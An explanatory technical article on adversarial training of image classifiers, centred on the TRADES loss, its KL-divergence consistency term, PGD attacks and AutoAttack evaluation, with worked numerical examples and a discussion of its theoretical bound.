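# KL-divergence regularisation in adversarial training: TRADES-style losses and their alternatives

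## What do adversarial training and robust accuracy mean?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when someone slightly alters an input to mislead it. The classifier learns from copies of the training examples that an attack has altered, sometimes together with the originals. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, one of the best-known forms of adversarial training. The TRADES loss adds a penalty to the usual training objective for the difference between the classifier's predictions on the original and altered inputs. The standard measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. Researchers have since tried squared error and other measures in its place, hoping to improve accuracy, robustness or both.

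### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that differs very little from an ordinary one but that the classifier gets wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. When they changed each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, in a single calculated step, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

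Researchers define "very little" with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and what the attacker may change. They usually assume a white-box attacker, who has access to the whole network, including its weights. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change and is meaningful only with a specified norm, the rule for measuring that size.

The most studied case is CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one of those numbers, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by up to 8 each. A value of 100, for example, can become anything from 92 to 108. Papers that rescale pixel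 values to between 0 and 1 often write the same budget as 0.031.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that researchers choose such budgets so that the correct label should stay the same under any perturbation within them. At 8/255, this holds for most images but not all.

### Logits, cross-entropy and KL divergence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

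pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of (1.95, 0.69, 0), for instance, give probabilities of about (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Adding the same number to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, but multiplying the logits changes them. If all three logits double, the first class still leads, but its probability rises to 0.91. Two networks can thus make identical decisions with very different confidence, which matters when someone attacks them.

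Suppose a problem has three classes, with the true class listed first. On the clean image, the network predicts p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which is correct. An attacker then alters the image within the budget, and the prediction becomes q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The second class now has the highest probability, so the predicted label changes.

Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.357 nats on the clean image and 0.916 nats on the perturbed one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits, which equals the predicted probabilities minus the label. The gradient for the clean prediction is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so a training step raises the first logit and lowers the other two. The gradient shrinks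 towards zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1.

Cross-entropy also works between two full predictions, and it then has two parts:

- cross-entropy: CE(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ
- entropy: H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ
- KL divergence: KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and for three classes it peaks at log 3, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely. KL divergence measures how poorly q approximates p. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, although individual classes can contribute negative terms, as the running example shows.

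| Class | Clean p | Perturbed q | p log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3917 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1833 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.208 |

KL(p‖q) = 0.208 nats, but swapping the arguments gives KL(q‖p) = 0.234 nats. This asymmetry is one reason mathematicians call KL a divergence and not a distance.

The three quantities are related by CE(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q). In the example, 1.010 = 0.802 + 0.208. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) writes out this identity for softmax predictions and shows that when p is fixed, H(p) is constant, so cross-entropy and KL divergence have the same gradient with respect to the logits behind q. A hard label is a fixed p with zero entropy, so in ordinary training the two losses are equal. In TRADES, p is the network's own prediction on the clean image. It comes from the same weights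 as q and changes during training, so H(p) is not constant and the choice between the two losses affects training.

### Projected gradient descent and PGD-AT

To find an adversarial example, an attacker searches the budget for the change that makes the loss as large as possible. With 3,072 values to adjust, trying every combination is hopeless. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), climbs the loss instead:

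1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, leaving the network's weights alone.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
4. Clip any value that has left the budget back to its edge, then repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the clipping, θ for the weights, y for the label and L for the loss:

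xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Mądry and colleagues built a training method on this attack, which later papers call PGD-AT or standard adversarial training. Its objective has a maximisation inside a minimisation:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, E is the average over labelled examples, and L is cross-entropy. The inner part searches for the worst permitted change to each image, and the outer part searches for weights that keep the loss low on the changed images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then makes one ordinary weight update on the attacked images with their true labels. Unlike the TRADES loss, this loss does not include the clean images.

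For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, within the budget of 8 levels. Ten steps of the same size are now common. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for a ten-step attack at nine times that of a normal training iteration.

PGD is not guaranteed to solve the inner problem, because the loss has many local maxima as a function of the pixels and PGD can stop at any of them. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD does. Danskin's theorem gives a theoretical reason to train on the attacked image, since it implies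 that the gradient at the worst case is a valid direction for improving the weights. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share it gets right under every change within the budget. Making no change is within the budget, so strict robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues state the equivalent fact that robust error is at least as large as natural error.

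Nobody can compute the strict figure for a network of realistic size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Papers instead report robust accuracy as the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. A successful attack proves that a misclassified image exists within the budget, but a failed attack may have missed one. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true worst case for those test images, and a better attack can only lower it. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these tend to fall far below the true value for networks trained without certification.

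How loose the upper bound is depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 87.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy falls to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, to 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and to 45.8% with twenty steps. Reporting only the one-step result would have overstated the network's robustness by more than ten points.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing defences, and attributes much of this to the difficulty of evaluating defences. One cause of this difficulty is gradient masking, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) treats as a lack of useful gradients. Attacks that follow gradients then fail, although adversarial inputs still exist.

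### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The common remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* to avoid tuning for each new model. Two of the four are versions of PGD with an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls. One maximises the cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of differences between logits. This ratio stays the same when all the logits grow or shrink by the same factor, so a network's high confidence does not stall the attack as it can with cross-entropy. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four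 attacks fail on it, so the combined robust accuracy can be lower than under any single attack. For example, if one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 3 to 6, each alone gives 60% robust accuracy, but together they give 40%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and it dropped by more than ten points for 13 models. For the version of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 PGD-AT model that they tested, robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The conjecture about gradient attacks was therefore slightly optimistic, but the defence remained effective.

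RobustBench is the public leaderboard that grew out of this exercise. It runs AutoAttack at fixed budgets, which in the ℓ∞ case are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, and shows the robust accuracy under such an attack if it is lower. To ensure that a standard test is fair, Croce and colleagues exclude networks that have zero gradients, randomness in their predictions, or an optimisation loop for each input.

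Recent papers still use this protocol. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of fast one-step adversarial training, works at 8/255 and reports the full AutoAttack on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. Its method beats the strongest published fast competitor by 0.46 points. Small departures from the protocol can shift results by about that much. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the attack steps from 100 to 40, and its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. That is harmless within one table, where every model is evaluated the same way, but it can be as large as the whole difference between methods from separate papers.

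*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the leaderboard's entries, lists 98 models in the CIFAR-10 table at 8/255, with average accuracies of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust. The most robust model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that the same model scored 78.21% when its developers tested it with plain 50-step PGD, which overstates its robust accuracy by about three points.

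Even a perfect defence would probably not reach 100% on this test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had used to fool their best network, and estimated from the answers that human accuracy under attack is around 90%. In the other 10% or so of cases, the attack had changed the image enough that the original label no longer fitted. The study was small and used images made against a single network, but their separate extrapolation from model size and training data also levelled off near 90%.

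## How does the TRADES loss work, step by step?

TRADES keeps the ordinary training loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for the largest change in the prediction that an attacker can cause. The name is short for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization". Write f(x) for the network's probabilities on the clean image x, and f(x′) for its probabilities on a perturbed copy x′. The objective is then:

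min over θ of E[ CE(y, f(x)) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) ]

The cross-entropy on the left is the clean term, the only one that ordinary training minimises. The consistency term is the largest KL divergence that any permitted change to the image can produce, and β sets its weight. Zhang and colleagues motivate this form with an upper bound on robust error.

At β = 0 the objective is ordinary training. If β is extremely large, the easiest solution is a network that gives every image the same probabilities, which makes its predictions perfectly consistent but useless for classification. The official TRADES code page suggests values from 1 to 10 and notes that larger values make models more robust but less accurate. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is 6.

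### One training step

Algorithm 1 of the TRADES paper runs an attack inside each weight update. With the paper's CIFAR-10 settings, and pixel values between 0 and 1, one step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 labelled images.
2. Copy each image and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value. This is the starting point for x′.
3. Compute the gradient of the divergence between f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the pixels of x′, leaving the weights alone.
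4. Move every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Clip any value that is now more than 0.031 from the original back to that limit.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the attack has taken K = 10 steps.
7. Add the clean term and β times the consistency term for each image, average over the batch, and update the weights once.

Suppose one pixel value is 0.500, the noise makes it 0.501, and its gradient stays positive. The first four steps move it to 0.508, 0.515, 0.522 and 0.529. The fifth would move it to 0.536, so clipping reduces it to 0.531, the edge of the budget. Ten steps are therefore more than enough to reach the edge, and the attack can use the remaining steps to adjust pixels whose gradients change sign.

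This is the PGD attack described earlier with two changes. It maximises the consistency term instead of the cross-entropy with the true label, and it starts very close to the clean image instead of at a random point within the perturbation budget.

The attack cannot start exactly at x, because the divergence has its minimum at x′ = x, where its gradient is zero. With respect to the logits behind f(x′), the gradient is f(x′) − f(x), which is zero when the two predictions agree. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack would stay at x for all ten steps and the consistency term would contribute nothing to training. PGD-AT does not have this problem, because the corresponding gradient of its attack loss is the prediction minus the label, and a softmax prediction never exactly equals a hard label.

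A very small amount of noise is enough because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. With a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255, the input stays so close to the minimum that the gradient is tiny, but the first step is still as long as every later one.

### What the code settles

The pseudocode leaves several choices open, including the divergence. Zhang and colleagues write the consistency term with a generic loss L, say they use cross-entropy for the experiments on β, and note that the clean and perturbed predictions can be swapped. Implementations use KL divergence. The attack loop in a PyTorch forum post, *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, passes the log-probabilities of the perturbed image to PyTorch's KL function as the input and the probabilities of the clean image as the target. This gives KL(clean‖perturbed),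 the forward direction. The TRADES attack in the Torchattacks library uses the same direction.

Later papers do not all order the arguments of the KL term the same way. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the forward direction, with the clean prediction first, whereas *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the perturbed prediction first.

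Using cross-entropy instead of forward KL would lead the attack to the same adversarial images, since the clean prediction is constant while the attack runs, but it would change the weight update. In the running example, the clean prediction has an entropy of 0.802, so a network that gave identical predictions on both images would still incur a consistency loss of 6 × 0.802 = 4.81. Only a more confident prediction could reduce that loss.

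Whether gradients flow through the clean prediction during the weight update also matters. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) uses the chain rule to split the weight gradient of the consistency term into two parts. One part flows through the perturbed prediction while the clean one stays fixed, and the other flows through the clean prediction while the perturbed one stays fixed. The full TRADES gradient includes both. With p for the clean prediction and q for the perturbed one, the gradients of KL(p‖q) are:

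- with respect to the perturbed logits: qᵢ − pᵢ
- with respect to the clean logits: pᵢ · ( log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − KL(p‖q) )

In the running example, where p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), these gradients are (−0.3, 0.3, 0) and (0.246, −0.225, −0.021). A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the true class's logit on the perturbed image and lowers it on the clean image, which moves the two predictions towards each other.

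With β = 6, the consistency term's gradient on the clean logits is (1.47, −1.35, −0.13). The clean term's gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so on this image the combined loss pushes the clean confidence in the true class down, although the actual change also depends on how the shared weights link the two predictions. Code that detaches the clean prediction (treats it as a constant) during the weight update removes the consistency term's gradient on the clean logits, and so trains a different loss. Torchattacks detaches it during the attack, which is harmless because the clean prediction does not depend on x′.

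*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that the TRADES code switches the network to evaluation mode while it crafts the perturbed images. This affects batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales the values inside a network, using the averages of the current batch in training mode and averages stored from earlier batches in evaluation mode. In evaluation mode, the prediction for one image does not depend on the others in the batch, and the attack's many passes leave the stored averages unchanged. However, if the update runs in training mode, the attack targets a slightly different function from the one that the update trains.

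Averaging is a likely source of bugs when reimplementing the loss. The forum code sums the KL divergence over the batch during the attack, where the scale doesn't matter because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. In the weight update, the scale matters as much as β. Algorithm 1 divides by the number of images, but PyTorch's KL function by default also divides by the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, that default would reduce β = 6 to an effective 0.6.

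### What the loss rewards and penalises

For the running example, the clean term is 0.357 and the divergence, to one more decimal place than before, is 0.2085. The TRADES loss with β = 6 is

0.357 + 6 × 0.2085 = 1.608

and the PGD-AT loss is 0.916, the cross-entropy on the perturbed image alone. The two totals are not comparable in size, since β is a free choice. What differs is how training can lower them. PGD-AT can lower its loss only by raising the true class's probability on the perturbed image, whatever happens on the clean one. TRADES can lower its loss by making the clean prediction more correct or by bringing the two predictions closer together.

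The table keeps the clean prediction at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and varies the perturbed one.

| Perturbed prediction | KL(clean‖perturbed) | TRADES loss, β = 6 | PGD-AT loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.208 | 1.608 | 0.916 |
| (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) | 0.338 | 2.387 | 0.051 |

In the last row, the perturbation has made the network more confident in the correct class. PGD-AT gives this almost no loss, but TRADES gives it the highest loss of the three, because KL divergence measures how far the prediction has moved, regardless of whether the move was harmful. If both changed predictions were reachable within the perturbation budget, the TRADES attack would select the one that is still correct. The consistency term is therefore stricter than robustness requires, since robust accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability.

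The loss can also be more lenient. If a network predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) on the clean image and on every permitted copy of it, the consistency term is zero even though every prediction is wrong. Only the clean term, at 2.303, pushes the network towards the right answer.

The balance between the terms shifts during training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* finds that the clean cross-entropy dominates the TRADES gradient in the first epochs (passes through the training set). This is expected from the formula, because a new network gives each of the ten classes a probability of around 0.1 on any image. The clean term is then about 2.3 (log 10), while the divergence between two nearly uniform predictions is close to zero. The divergence term has little effect until the network has learned to tell the classes apart.

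### Training on images without labels

The clean term uses the true label y, but the consistency term and the attack do not. Zhang and colleagues point out that this makes TRADES easy to extend to unlabelled images. The consistency term estimates an average over all the images the network might be given, and more images improve that estimate whether or not they are labelled.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* combines TRADES with robust self-training. An ordinary network first learns from the labelled images alone. A second network then trains on both labelled and unlabelled images, and a weight λ (unrelated to the λ in the TRADES paper) divides the loss between the two sets. On labelled images, the loss is the usual clean term plus β times a KL term. On unlabelled images, the first network's predictions replace the missing labels in the clean term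 and the second network's own clean prediction in the KL term, so the target in the KL term is fixed.

The original consistency term can be computed on unlabelled images. PGD-AT can use these images only if each is first assigned a label, and a wrong label then affects its entire loss on that image.

### The results of 2019

Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10, a wide residual network, for 100 epochs. It has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. They tested it with a 20-step PGD attack at a budget of 0.031, and included three older regularisation-based methods, two of which appear below.

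| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| Consistency under random noise | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 95.34% | 0% |

With β = 6, TRADES had 9.57 points higher robust accuracy than PGD-AT and 2.38 points lower clean accuracy. With β = 1, it had higher robust and clean accuracy than PGD-AT. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the β = 6 model's robust accuracy only to 56.43%, though stronger attacks later reduced it to about 53%.

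Robustness depends heavily on the inner maximisation, because a network can be stable under nearly all small changes and still fail under the few that an attacker would pick. The noise-based method also penalises differences between predictions on an image and a perturbed copy, but it creates the copy with random Gaussian noise instead of an attack. Its clean accuracy was almost ten points higher than that of TRADES with β = 6, but it had practically no robustness.

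On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, TRADES and PGD-AT performed almost equally. With perturbations limited to 0.3, TRADES reached 99.48% clean accuracy and 96.07% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 99.36% and 96.01% for PGD-AT.

The paper also reports transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker computes perturbations on one network and applies them to another. With perturbations from an ordinarily trained network, TRADES had 87.60% accuracy and PGD-AT had 84.39%. When each robust model was tested on perturbations computed on the other, TRADES had 70.14% accuracy and PGD-AT had 66.00%. This second comparison is less controlled because the two models were tested on different perturbed images.

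The method also won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had 1,995 submissions. Entrants defended classifiers for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, against attackers who saw only the predicted labels. Each defence's score was the average ℓ2 norm of the smallest perturbation that made it misclassify an image. The TRADES entry beat the runner-up by 11.41%. According to the official code page, an attack that used a TRADES model to generate its perturbations also won the targeted-attack track, where the aim is to force a particular wrong label.

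Not all of the 9.57-point gain over PGD-AT comes from the loss. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* cites 2020 work in which PGD-AT matched the gains of nearly all later methods, including TRADES, when training was stopped early, before robustness on new images declined. The TRADES code itself stops one epoch after the learning rate drops. Even without early stopping, the 2020 version of PGD-AT was much more robust than the original. Its settings differed from those in the TRADES code in several ways, including a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.0005 rather than 0.0002. The 2019 table therefore compares two complete training recipes and cannot isolate the effect of the consistency term.

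### Computing cost

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per batch. PGD-AT with ten attack steps needs eleven of each, ten for the attack and one for the update. TRADES needs about twelve, because its update covers both the clean and the perturbed images. The attack also requires the clean prediction. Torchattacks computes it once and stores it, while the forum code recomputes it at every step, which adds up to nine unnecessary forward passes. By this count TRADES takes roughly a tenth more computation than PGD-AT with the same number of steps, and somewhat more if the code recomputes the clean prediction.

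Zhang and colleagues put adversarial training in general at more than ten times slower than ordinary training, but the measured slowdown can be smaller. *Ignition Phase* (2025) timed a ResNet-50 on a single RTX 4090D graphics card at 19.25 seconds per epoch for ordinary training and 123.85 seconds for adversarial training with 20-step PGD. This is a factor of 6.4, compared with the 21 expected from counting passes. The paper also replaces the first 10 to 30 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones, which saves 8% to 25% of the total time.

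Fast adversarial training saves more time by cutting the attack to a single step. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained a ResNet-18 with each for 100 epochs, without extra data. They did not include TRADES, but their PGD-AT results are a reasonable guide to its training time. On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT with weight averaging took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. The single-step method LIET took 2,605 seconds and reached 49.99%. NuAT, whose consistency term uses a matrix norm instead of KL divergence, took 2,937 seconds and reached 50.10%.

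Single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes robust to the single-step attack used in training but loses its robustness to stronger ones. Some methods are also unstable across datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, NuAT's accuracy fell to 10.20% under AutoAttack, while PGD-AT with weight averaging reached 19.77%.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) introduced a single-step method that adapts its step size to the curvature of the loss. They included TRADES, with β = 6 and ten attack steps, among the computationally demanding methods that a fast one should try to match. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method and measured accuracy under PGD at several budgets.

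| Training method | Attack steps in training | 3/255 | 9/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single-step (FGSM) | 1 | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 69.08% | 44.31% | 14.21% |
| SORA | 1 | 68.97% | 43.97% | 14.17% |
| PGD-AT | 10 | 70.50% | 45.94% | 16.96% |
| TRADES | 10 | 69.05% | 45.87% | 20.05% |

The network in the FGSM row shows catastrophic overfitting. At a budget of 5/255, it classified 91.33% of images correctly under the single-step attack but 0.04% under PGD. The better single-step methods are within two points of TRADES at 9/255, which is close to the usual training budget of 8/255, but trail it by about six points at 17/255. In this comparison, which uses the same architecture for TRADES and PGD-AT, the two are level at 9/255 and TRADES leads by three points at 17/255.

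## Why was KL divergence chosen, and does the theory require it?

TRADES took KL divergence from earlier regularisation methods, and its theory does not require it. Zhang and colleagues prove their bound on robust error for two classes, using a different penalty, and extend the idea to many classes by analogy. Unlike KL divergence, the two-class penalty discourages predictions close to the decision boundary.

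### Stability training and virtual adversarial training

At least two earlier methods had added a consistency term to the ordinary training loss. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, wanted outputs that stay stable under everyday image processing such as JPEG compression, resizing and cropping. In one of their examples, a network gave the class "fox" a score of 27% on one video frame and 63% on the next, although people cannot tell the two frames apart. Their loss is

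L₀(x) + α · D( f(x), f(x′) )

where L₀ is the ordinary loss, x′ is a copy of the image with random Gaussian noise, and D measures the difference between the two outputs. They kept L₀ off the noisy copies because training on those directly made the network underfit. On an image-ranking task, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 and then 5,065 as the noise increased. TRADES has the same structure, with the label attached only to the clean image.

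For classification, Zheng and colleagues name KL divergence as their D, but their formula, −Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x′), is cross-entropy. The two differ by the entropy of the clean prediction, and this difference matters for the theory.

In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) replaced the random noise with a worst-case perturbation. They searched for the perturbation r, with ℓ2 norm at most ε, that maximises KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + r) ), and penalised that maximum. The search needs no label because it uses the network's own prediction instead, which is why the method is called "virtual". They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, especially when few training images have labels, and not to defend against an attacker.

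The divergence has zero gradient at the clean input, so they approximated it near r = 0 by ½ rᵀHr, where H is its matrix of second derivatives. The worst direction is then the leading eigenvector of H, which they estimated by starting from a random direction and multiplying by H. One multiplication was enough in their experiments.

In a follow-up paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) got lower test error by choosing the direction of the perturbation adversarially than by choosing it at random. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labels had a test error of 14.87% with virtual adversarial perturbations and 18.56% with random ones.

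The one reason the 2015 paper gives for measuring smoothness with KL divergence is that the penalty does not depend on how the model's parameters are written. Replacing a weight θ by θ³ throughout a formula changes an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights, even if the model can still produce the same predictions, but it does not change a penalty on the predictions themselves. However, any measure that depends only on the outputs has this property, including squared error between predictions. The 2017 paper defines the method for a general divergence D and then chooses KL for the experiments.

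TRADES kept the clean loss, the worst-case consistency term and the label-free attack from virtual adversarial training. It changed the goal to adversarial robustness, used the ℓ∞ norm and ran a longer attack. It also lets gradients flow through the clean prediction during the weight update, whereas Miyato and colleagues held that prediction fixed because their networks generalised better that way. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their loss from virtual adversarial training mainly by its theoretical guarantee, so the distinction depends largely on how strong that guarantee is.

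### Splitting robust error

The guarantee starts from two classes, labelled Y = +1 and Y = −1. The network outputs a single score f(X), whose sign gives the predicted class. A prediction is correct when f(X)Y is positive.

An input can count towards robust error in two ways, which cannot overlap. Either the prediction is already wrong on the clean input, or it is right but the decision boundary lies within the attacker's reach. Hence

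robust error = natural error + boundary error

where boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but an attacker can flip. The same split works for any number of classes.

In the 2019 results, the gain of TRADES came from lower boundary error. 20-step PGD found a boundary error of 40.26% for PGD-AT and 28.31% for TRADES with β = 6. This drop of 11.95 points was much larger than the small rise in natural error.

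Reducing natural error can increase boundary error. Zhang and colleagues construct a one-dimensional problem in which the label alternates between stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier labels every stripe correctly, so it has no natural error, but an attacker can push every input into the next stripe, which makes its robust error 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

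### The bound for two classes

Neither part of the error has a useful gradient, because each input counts as 0 or 1. Training therefore minimises a smoother surrogate loss φ(α), where α = f(X)Y. Common choices are the hinge loss max(1 − α, 0) and the logistic loss log₂(1 + exp(−α)).

A surrogate is only useful if lowering it leads to the right decisions. Suppose inputs of a certain kind have the positive label with probability η. The expected surrogate loss for giving them the score α is

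C(α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α)

The loss φ is *classification-calibrated* if, for every η other than ½, the lowest value of C over scores with the wrong sign is strictly higher than its lowest value overall. For the logistic loss with η = 0.7, C is lowest at a score of 0.85, where it equals 0.881, and it is at least 1 for any score with the wrong sign. A function ψ measures this gap and converts excess error into the smallest excess surrogate loss that can accompany it.

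Theorem 3.1 of the TRADES paper then states that, for a non-negative calibrated φ with φ(0) ≥ 1 and any λ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E[ max over x′ of φ( f(X) f(x′) / λ ) ]

The left side is the gap between the network's robust error and the lowest natural error any classifier could reach. The first term on the right depends on how far the clean surrogate loss R_φ is from its minimum R*_φ, and the second term is the regulariser.

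The proof is short:

1. Split the robust error into natural and boundary error.
2. Bound the excess natural error with ψ⁻¹, a standard result for calibrated losses.
3. Replace the boundary error with the share of all inputs near the boundary, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. This can only increase it.
4. An input is near the boundary if some permitted x′ has a score of the opposite sign, which makes the product f(X)f(x′) negative. The usual surrogates are at least 1 for every negative argument, so φ of that product is at least 1.

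The logistic loss uses a base-2 logarithm to satisfy the requirement φ(0) ≥ 1. With a natural logarithm, φ(0) would be 0.693, and a flipped prediction could have a loss below 1.

The training objective differs slightly from this bound because Zhang and colleagues drop ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and rely on λ to compensate. Dropping ψ⁻¹ has no effect for the hinge loss, but it matters for the logistic loss, where an excess loss of 0.01 is compatible with about 12 percentage points of excess error, compared with 1 point for the hinge loss.

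The TRADES paper tested the bound by training a network with the hinge loss to separate handwritten 1s from 3s. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, which the paper presents as evidence that the bound is tight. But the robust error was only 0.57% to 0.66%, so the bound was about twice the quantity it bounded. The task is also so easy that almost any sensible bound would be small.

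### What the lower bound establishes

Theorem 3.2 shows that no bound of this kind can be tighter for all distributions and classifiers at once. For any value between 0 and 1, there are a data distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the excess robust error equals that value and the inequality is as close to equality as desired.

The construction is less informative about robustness than the theorem's statement suggests. It uses two points and a classifier whose score is negative everywhere, so there is no decision boundary and no boundary error. All the excess comes from wrong answers on clean inputs. The product f(X)f(x′) is always positive, so a small enough λ makes the regulariser negligible. The theorem therefore shows that the ψ⁻¹ term is tight but does not test whether the regulariser is a good estimate of boundary error. It also shows only that one bad case exists, which gives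 no information about trained networks on images.

### From two classes to ten

For more than two classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a multi-class calibrated loss, such as cross-entropy, applied to the two predictions. They call this extension a heuristic. A multi-class loss is calibrated if minimising it also minimises classification error, but this property is defined for a loss that compares a prediction with a true label, and here the loss compares two predictions. In the theorem, the constant λ divides the product inside φ, whereas in the multi-class loss 1/λ multiplies the whole term and becomes β.

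Implementations use KL divergence where the TRADES paper uses cross-entropy. When the clean prediction is the target, this substitution doesn't change the attack, but it removes the gradient of the clean prediction's entropy from the weight update.

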